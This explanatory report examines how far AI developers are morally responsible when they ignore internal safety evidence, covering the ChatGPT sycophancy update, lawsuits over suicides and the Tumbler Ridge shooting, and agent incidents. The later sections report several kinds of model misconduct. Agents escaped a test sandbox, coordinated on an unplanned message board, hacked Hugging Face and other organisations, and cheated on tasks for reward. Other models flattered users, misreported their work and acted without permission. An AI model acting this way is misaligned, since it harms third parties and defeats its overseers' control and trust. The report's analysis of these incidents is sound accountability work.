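# Moral Responsibility of AI Developers for Ignored Internal Safety Evidence

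## What does it mean for an AI developer to ignore its own safety evidence?

An AI developer is a company that trains and releases AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers test their models before release and monitor how people use them afterwards, and their employees sometimes warn of dangers. These test results, monitoring records and warnings are the company's internal safety evidence.

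When an AI model does harm and it emerges that somebody in the company saw the harm coming, critics tend to say that the company ignored the warning. NASA faced the same complaint after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, as did Ford over the Pinto, a small car that it marketed although, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a blog at the University of Texas, the car routinely failed rear-end collision tests. But "ignored" covers conduct ranging from an honest misjudgement to something close to indifference to human life, and "responsible" is almost as vague. Both words need to be defined before anyone can say whether a developer deserves blame.

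### Where the evidence comes from

The earliest evidence comes from tests before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy on severe risks it adopted in April 2025, requires automated tests for every model in scope, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. If the scores leave doubt, slower tests may follow, in which experts try to provoke the model into misbehaving (red-teaming) or outside evaluators run laboratory studies.

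A test that finds no dangerous abilities is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. People who attack the model later may have better tools or more patience than the testers, so OpenAI treats the abilities found in testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers are also sometimes less thorough than they should be. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underrated its models.

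Outside testers give a second view, but the developer has a large say in how much of this evidence exists. OpenAI commits to using them only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic has given up some of that choice. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

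After release, the evidence comes from use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists automated monitoring, user complaints, concerns escalated by employees, and calls from regulators or the press among the ways the company can learn about an incident. Monitoring can find problems that tests missed, so a developer whose tests came back clean can still have evidence of danger in its logs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from July 2026, describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways while staff were trying it internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

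Staff warnings are the least standardised kind of internal safety evidence. Any OpenAI employee can raise a concern about a breach of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company applies it. Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches that also forbids retaliation, and in 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

### From a finding to a release decision

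A release decision is the decision to deploy a model, keep it deployed or withdraw it. The largest developers govern these decisions with a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

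At OpenAI, staff gather the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. If a model reaches High, a second report must explain how the harm could happen, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

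The panel cannot stop the launch. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without consulting the panel. The same leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. A board committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them. This arrangement can be seen as weak, since the advisers owe their seats to the person they advise. However, it helps with assigning blame because an identifiable person has to approve the launch.

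How findings reach that person is less settled. Several teams share OpenAI's safety work, and OpenAI (2025) said that the teams monitoring live use pass what they learn back to the teams that work on models before release. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, as the journalist Constantin relates in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Neither side disputes that separate leads now cover fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says that they all report to its head of safety. Constantin worried that no single team any longer sees all the risks together. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, the head of safety hears from every lead, but much depends on what the leads choose to report.

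The safety rules are also changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was coming. The following month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers also now make important decisions well before public launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that takes place before the company's own staff start using a model, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue certain training runs.

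These frameworks are limited to disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and the company's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The advisory panel may never review a chatbot for harming people one at a time over months of conversation. Evidence of that harm goes through other teams, under rules the public knows much less about.

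### Five things that "ignoring" can mean

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot, and the only danger is that it might explain how to make a poison gas.

The developer may never look for the evidence. *It tests the chatbot's refusals only in English, because its managers suspect that tests in other languages would go badly and delay the launch.* These managers are wilfully ignorant, meaning that they deliberately avoid finding out something they suspect to be true. Many failures to look are more innocent, because nobody can test for everything. An untested danger counts against a developer only if the developer had some reason to test for it.

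In other cases somebody does look, but the finding never reaches the people who decide on the release. *A tester discovers that the chatbot gives the recipe in Portuguese, and the team leader leaves this out of the report to the release committee.* The team leader may be hiding bad news, or may have had only two pages for forty results. Either way, the committee members don't know about the finding and can truthfully say that nobody told them.

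Reinterpretation is harder to judge. *The committee reads the Portuguese result and concludes that anyone able to make the gas would not need a chatbot.* That could be right. Test results need interpreting, and OpenAI's panel is supposed to weigh how sound a test was before relying on it. This leaves a lot of room for judgement, and the room seems to be growing. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate entry-level AI research, it conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI says that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not show the opposite. Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution. It is fair to ask a committee that explains away a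 bad result whether it would have found the same faults in a test with a good one.

A decision-maker can also overrule the warning. *The committee asks for a month to repair the fault, but the chief executive thinks the danger far-fetched and launches on the planned day.* The information reached the chief executive and the experts read it correctly, but the chief executive disagrees with them. Frameworks like OpenAI's permit this, so overruling the committee does not breach procedure. Whether the decision is justified depends on the chief executive's reasons for thinking the specialists were wrong.

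Lastly, the developer may take the risk knowingly. *The chief executive accepts that somebody may well make the gas with the chatbot's help, but launches because a competitor's product comes out the same week.* "Ignoring" is an odd word for this, since the chief executive believed the evidence and decided that something else mattered more. Taking a known risk is not always wrong. Carmakers and drug companies do it with every product, and under OpenAI's framework, accepting leftover risk is part of the chief executive's job. Taking the risk becomes reckless when nothing justifies it, and a competitor's launch date is a poor reason to risk a poisoning.

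In real cases, these ways of ignoring evidence occur together. A team that expects its superiors to explain a result away may stop reporting such results, and then stop looking for them.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the launch goes ahead and a man kills his neighbours with poison gas he made by following the chatbot's instructions. If he could not have made it without them, the developer is causally responsible because its product is among the causes of the deaths. The shop that sold him the ingredients is causally responsible too, though it may have done nothing wrong. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility for this sort of reason.

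The same entry sets aside another sense of responsibility, the duty that comes with a role, such as a lawyer's responsibility to a client. The team leader in the example had a duty of this kind to report the Portuguese result, and would have failed in it even if no one had ever asked the chatbot about gas. Ethics Unwrapped compares people who design and sell AI models to architects and aircraft engineers, and holds that they have the same obligation to protect people from harm.

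Blameworthiness is being open to justified moral criticism for what one did or failed to do. Liability is a legal requirement to pay, repair or undergo punishment. Either can exist without the other. A court can order a company to compensate people injured by a defective product even if everyone involved took reasonable care, and a manager can behave disgracefully without breaking any law.

All of this concerns what has already happened. A developer also has a forward-looking duty to withdraw the chatbot, warn other users, help the injured and fix whatever let the recipe through. This duty can fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as a chief executive who arrived the week after the launch. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues build their book on responsibility in large groups around this contrast. According to the bookseller Jongbloed's description, the book classes accountability,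 blameworthiness and liability as backward-looking, and obligation and virtue as forward-looking. Company statements often don't distinguish between the two. An executive who "takes full responsibility" after an accident is usually promising repairs, and may not be admitting fault.

### When blame is justified

An agent is usually blameworthy only if it can respond to reasons, breached a duty, knew what it was doing or was at fault for not knowing, and had control over what it did.

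The first condition for blame is that the agent can recognise a reason against an action and hold back because of it, which is why nobody blames a storm or a baby. A chief executive plainly meets this condition. There is a dispute about whether a company also meets it, over and above the people in it, as a group agent, meaning an organisation that can form judgements and act on them as a unit.

Blame requires a breach of duty, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution is not to blame if its model still causes harm. Some philosophers would loosen this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists Ishtiyaque Haji among those who tie blame to what people believe they are doing, so that someone who does a harmless thing believing it is wrong can deserve blame for it. On that view, a manager who buries what looks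 like a damning result is to blame even if the result later proves to be a testing error.

The knowledge condition is the most complicated. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a man, John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be directly to blame, it seems, John must be aware of what he is doing, why it is wrong, what might result and what he could do instead. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse. But if the mistake was his own fault, say because he threw away the instructions unread, his ignorance is culpable, and most philosophers accept that culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. The developer that tests only in English is in much the same position as John if he threw away the instructions.

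Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be blamed for a harm. Some think that someone blamed for a broken arm must have foreseen a broken arm, or something very like it, while others think it enough that he foresaw somebody getting hurt. This matters for developers because internal evidence almost never identifies the victim or the manner of the harm. It shows that a certain kind of failure happens at a certain rate. If blame required foresight of the particular injury, hardly any safety test could support it, which seems a good reason to prefer the looser view. Blame does not require certainty either. The encyclopedia gives Gideon Rosen's example of a man who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar instead. He was not justified in trusting the chemist, so he did not strictly know that it was arsenic, but he is no less to blame.

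On one standard account in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, control means that the agent could have done otherwise. As van de Poel and Sand point out, the risks of new technologies may be impossible to discover before they occur, which makes them hard to control. This is a serious defence for a developer whose model does something nobody had seen a model do, but a much weaker one for a developer that already had the finding on file and could have delayed the launch.

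Philosophers developed these conditions largely for individuals, but in a company different people can meet different conditions. The tester in the example had the knowledge but no control over the launch, while the chief executive had the control but, if the team leader's report was the only source of information, lacked the knowledge. The company as a whole can then seem to blame even though no one in it does. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes this as the definition of the problem of many hands from the book by van de Poel and colleagues. Each of the four conditions therefore has to be tested again on organisations, starting with what developers knew.

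## What did AI developers know before their chatbots were linked to deaths and delusions?

OpenAI has had to explain publicly what it knew about its chatbot, ChatGPT, at least three times since the spring of 2025. It did so after an update made the chatbot flatter its users, after families blamed the chatbot for suicides and a murder, and then after it came out that OpenAI staff had worried about a user months before she killed eight people in a small Canadian town. OpenAI itself wrote the history of the flattering update. Most of the information about the deaths comes from staff who talked to reporters or from people suing the company, whose court complaints are meant to win their case and give only their side.

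### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was more sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the update, explains that a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

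Before the launch, the model did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the people OpenAI employs to talk to each new model at length reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying whether users became emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

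Whoever approved the update knew the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back a model with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it decided to launch. The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

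OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat bad behaviour such as deception or unreliability as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The admissions are embarrassing enough to be believable, and OpenAI published them within a week of withdrawing the update. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it left out who made the decision, how many testers had doubts and exactly what they wrote.

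As it stands, the launch is a fairly mild case of overruling a warning, because the testers had a hunch and a sensible manager could put more trust in the reactions of actual users. The failure to test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. OpenAI had good reason to run such a test, since staff had been discussing the danger and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone avoided the test on purpose. If an email showed that a manager had turned down a sycophancy test because it would delay the launch, this would be wilful ignorance. The decision to overrule the testers would also look much worse if a tester's notes showed concern about vulnerable users.

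### The suits over suicides and delusions

The flattering update lasted only a few days, but complaints about ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable people were not limited to it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's public statements about sycophancy with its actions. A New York Times article about people whose chatbot conversations had sent them "spiraling" prompted the comparison. The first of the prominent lawsuits was filed in August.

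Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and also lists as defendants ten employees whom the family could not yet name.

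The family's main allegation about what OpenAI knew is that its systems detected how serious Raine's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company cared more about keeping users engaged (Fortune, 2025). The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that the number of self-harm flags on Raine's account rose tenfold while the conversations continued. The Center, a non-profit organisation, advised the family's lawyers, so its account is the plaintiffs' version and not independent confirmation.

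If the figure is right, OpenAI's computers held a record of a boy in growing danger. It is much less clear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen that record, and it is hard to say whether a company knows something that only its software has flagged.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The first point is a limited defense, because it implies that ChatGPT detected signs of trouble each time it recommended help. On this account, both sides agree that there were warning signs but disagree about whether OpenAI should have done more than repeat the advice.

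The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, also told Fortune that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. He was referring to GPT-4o as first released in May 2024, not the flattering update a year later. If OpenAI cut its tests short to release the model sooner, it failed to look for evidence, which is a different fault from leaving flags unread once the model was in use. Edelson said he expected to prove to a jury that the company had benefited from the rush. The rush remains an allegation until a jury or an internal document confirms it. Kris Yotam's wiki, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, describes the case as ongoing.

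The best-known case about delusions involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. His estate sued in federal court in December 2025, and his mother's estate has a separate suit in a state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case go ahead. He was ruling on whether the two suits could run at once, and made no finding about OpenAI's conduct or what it knew. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one.

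Internal documents may also come out through a state investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 a group of US states was investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users and had subpoenaed it. OpenAI pointed to its protections for minors and for people in difficulty in response. A month earlier, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it had announced changes to help the chatbot notice danger that builds gradually over a conversation. The changes imply that ChatGPT used to be worse at this, but not that OpenAI knew how much worse when Raine was using it.

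If the family is right about the flags, the most likely explanation is that nobody who could act on them saw them, possibly because OpenAI had not arranged for a person to review them. That would be bad, but not as bad as the family's allegation about motive. If managers knew that such conversations were continuing and allowed them for the sake of engagement, they took the risk knowingly, which would be hard to justify. The access log for Raine's flags would help considerably in deciding between these two explanations. For the allegation about testing, the most useful document would be the GPT-4o test plan as it stood before anyone set the launch date.

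OpenAI also faces a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI staff had read some of the killer's conversations and debated what to do.

### Tumbler Ridge

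In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and an automated system flagged her posts. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that about a dozen employees then debated whether to act. According to The Standard's account of the same report, some of them thought the posts signaled real violence to come and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

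On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once her name was public, it found that she had been using a second ChatGPT account.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed that human reviewers had considered whether the user's account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's threshold for referral at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (AJC, 2026).

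OpenAI and the Journal's sources agree that software flagged the account, that people reviewed it, and that OpenAI banned the user without telling the police. They don't settle who made that decision. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of the Journal's report, the staff themselves debated calling the police and decided against it. But the government of British Columbia claims in a lawsuit filed in September 2026 that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and the leadership refused, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The province says that Altman was among those who overruled the staff. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post drawing on the Guardian, reports that the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal for that claim. The newspaper report and the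 lawsuit therefore rely partly on the same evidence and should not be counted as independent sources.

In a complaint filed on 8 December 2026, Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges that OpenAI's investigations team asked for a referral and was refused twice, and that worries about the company's reputation and valuation influenced the refusals. OpenAI denies this. *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company told the court that Altman was not involved and that the decision had nothing to do with protecting its valuation, its image or a stock market listing. No court has yet ruled on either version.

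The conversations are now partly public. OpenAI asked the court to keep them sealed, citing privacy and the police investigation among other reasons. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, noting that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She let the parties withhold little beyond guidance on making weapons and explosives.

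In *'Barbie with a body count'* (2026), Johnson quotes a message from the spring of 2025 in which Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about doing harm, for instance in a mass casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without intent to act were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In another exchange she proposed a shooting at a mall in Edmonton, and the chatbot allegedly replied, "I'm not calling the cops."

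Nothing published so far shows which of these messages OpenAI's reviewers read. They cannot have seen all of them, because OpenAI had already banned Van Rootselaar's first account when she asked, about six months before the attack, whether people would idolise her for a mass shooting. The messages from the spring are more awkward for the company because they came before the ban. A reviewer who had read them would have had strong grounds for thinking her dangerous, though perhaps no date or definite plan.

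OpenAI says that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also said more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. These numbers are a reasonable defense against the charge that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, but a much weaker one against the charge that OpenAI should have called the police, since 1,800 refusals are also a sign that something was wrong with the user.

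### When should a developer tell the police?

There is a serious argument for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police. People write about violence when they are frightened, angry or working on a novel. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users wrote something that alarmed a reviewer, that would be 5,000 people a week, nearly all of them harmless. A police visit can endanger someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect to be reported may stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI drew angry responses when it admitted that it sometimes reported users. Futurism quoted a blogger who compared the practice to the government surveillance exposed by Edward Snowden, and a public defender who worried about lawyers' confidential queries.

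OpenAI employees disagreed about this too. According to a Journal report that Inshorts summarised in *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, staff at one meeting pushed for more than the 15 to 30 referrals the company typically made each year, while its lawyers argued for users' privacy.

Altman has said that conversations with ChatGPT should be as private as those with a therapist, a lawyer or a doctor. But in the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The company seems to want a therapist's confidentiality without the exception that comes with it. OpenAI could fairly reply that a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer sees only text from a stranger. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence that a threat is credible, but a weaker reason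 to wait until an attack is imminent, because somebody can be serious about killing people long before deciding when to attack.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards this view. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so it can refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. This does not prove the original decision was unreasonable, since people often improve rules after a disaster.

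However, work on the new criteria began "several months" before the letter was written, and so before the shooting. If the new rules were in force by February, nobody had applied them to Van Rootselaar's old account, or the police would have heard about it. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, evidently saw the problem. In March he asked Altman to reassess every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

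The company has also tried to create options between banning a user and calling the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents who link their account to a teenager's may get a notification if reviewers see signs of acute distress, and adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. OpenAI introduced the parental controls only in the autumn of 2025, too late for the reviewers in June. The ban they chose predictably made OpenAI lose sight of a person who had worried a dozen of its staff. She opened another account, and the system for catching returning users missed it. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to set up a direct line to the Canadian police.

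In April 2026 Altman apologised in a letter to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to DW. By September victims, families and witnesses had filed 37 claims, and the province had filed its own. OpenAI maintains that it had no legal duty to warn the police and has asked the court to dismiss the suits. A hearing is due on 11 February 2027. The apology is consistent with OpenAI's legal position, but it makes it harder to argue that the decision not to alert the authorities was right.

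OpenAI reviewed the account and banned it in June 2025, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI's leaders overruled employees who had read the evidence correctly. On OpenAI's version, the reviewers judged in good faith that the messages fell short of the threshold, in which case the threshold itself is what deserves criticism. Stacey's complaint alleges something worse, that the company understood the danger and put its valuation first. The investigations team's written recommendation, if there was one, would probably settle the matter, provided it came with the messages the team had read and the name and reasons of whoever rejected it. It would also help to know whether OpenAI's software ever flagged the second account. If it did, the company had another warning before the attack and has yet to explain what happened to it.

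## How have AI developers responded to evidence that their models act outside instructions?

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had evidence about a user, and developers also have evidence about what their models do. This evidence matters more now that they run the models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, weeks after staff had seen signs of trouble and let the work continue. Developers have also shown some restraint. OpenAI has since shelved a model because of its test results, and Anthropic has delayed a training run.

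### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sealed test environment to keep them off the internet. The models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI said the models had run their own code on 41 servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

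On 12 May, an OpenAI agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were meant to work separately, but others found the note and added their own, creating an improvised message board on one of the company's internal services. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online without permission.

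On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service that hosted the board. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The next day OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

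Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff looked at the agents again. On 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public the next day. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing of the breach.

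OpenAI's handling of the message board its staff saw in May is the hardest part to excuse. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had traced an alert to it only a week before the outage.

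The decision on 27 June is easier to defend. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so strange network traffic could have looked like a sign that the test was working. But the responders also knew that agents were using an internal service in a way nobody had planned. The staff on call would have had a strong reason to stop the test if they knew that agents had already got onto the internet in May, but it is unclear whether they did.

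OpenAI also had evidence that it did not review at the time. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and the company already used software to scan this reasoning for misconduct in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. One agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized", and weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. When it reviewed its training records, it also found that agents had been cheating on their tasks more and more and that some had earned rewards for it, which reinforces cheating.

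OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could". The blog post's wording is a larger concession because it implies that the company fell short of a standard, not just that it missed an opportunity.

Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI expected the agents to attack another company and let them do it. However, almost everything known about the early signs comes from OpenAI. It invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and the safety research organisation Redwood Research to study the incident, and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. The two groups found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But as Forlini reported, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the events that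 matter most for assigning blame: the May sighting, the June alert and the response to the outage.

State authorities may uncover more. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four non-profit groups filed against five developers in November, opens with the incident.

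OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July and paused much of its other model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the default was to let it continue. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend and can block its release to the company's own staff. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using in July to watch its internal agents. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation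 of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified all three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

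In each incident, Anthropic had mistakenly told the model that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view is reasonable for a recent research model, which stopped once it worked out that its target was real. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which in all four of its runs recognised at some point that it was attacking a real company and carried on, although in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

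Anthropic acted within hours of checking its records, and it later disclosed break-ins that the victims had missed. But the earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in its files for up to three months. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. It had no specific warning comparable to the alert at OpenAI on 27 June, and its fault, if any, was that it had not checked. According to Axios, Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

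### Two decisions to hold back

In August OpenAI paused some work on a forthcoming model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

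OpenAI's cancellation of a flagship product is the clearest case so far of a developer acting on an alignment test. After a 2025 update that flattered users, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and it kept that promise. The timing also suited the company, since the announcement came a day before a White House meeting with AI executives and a week after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Still, the cancellation was an expensive way to improve its reputation, although the loss was limited because a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

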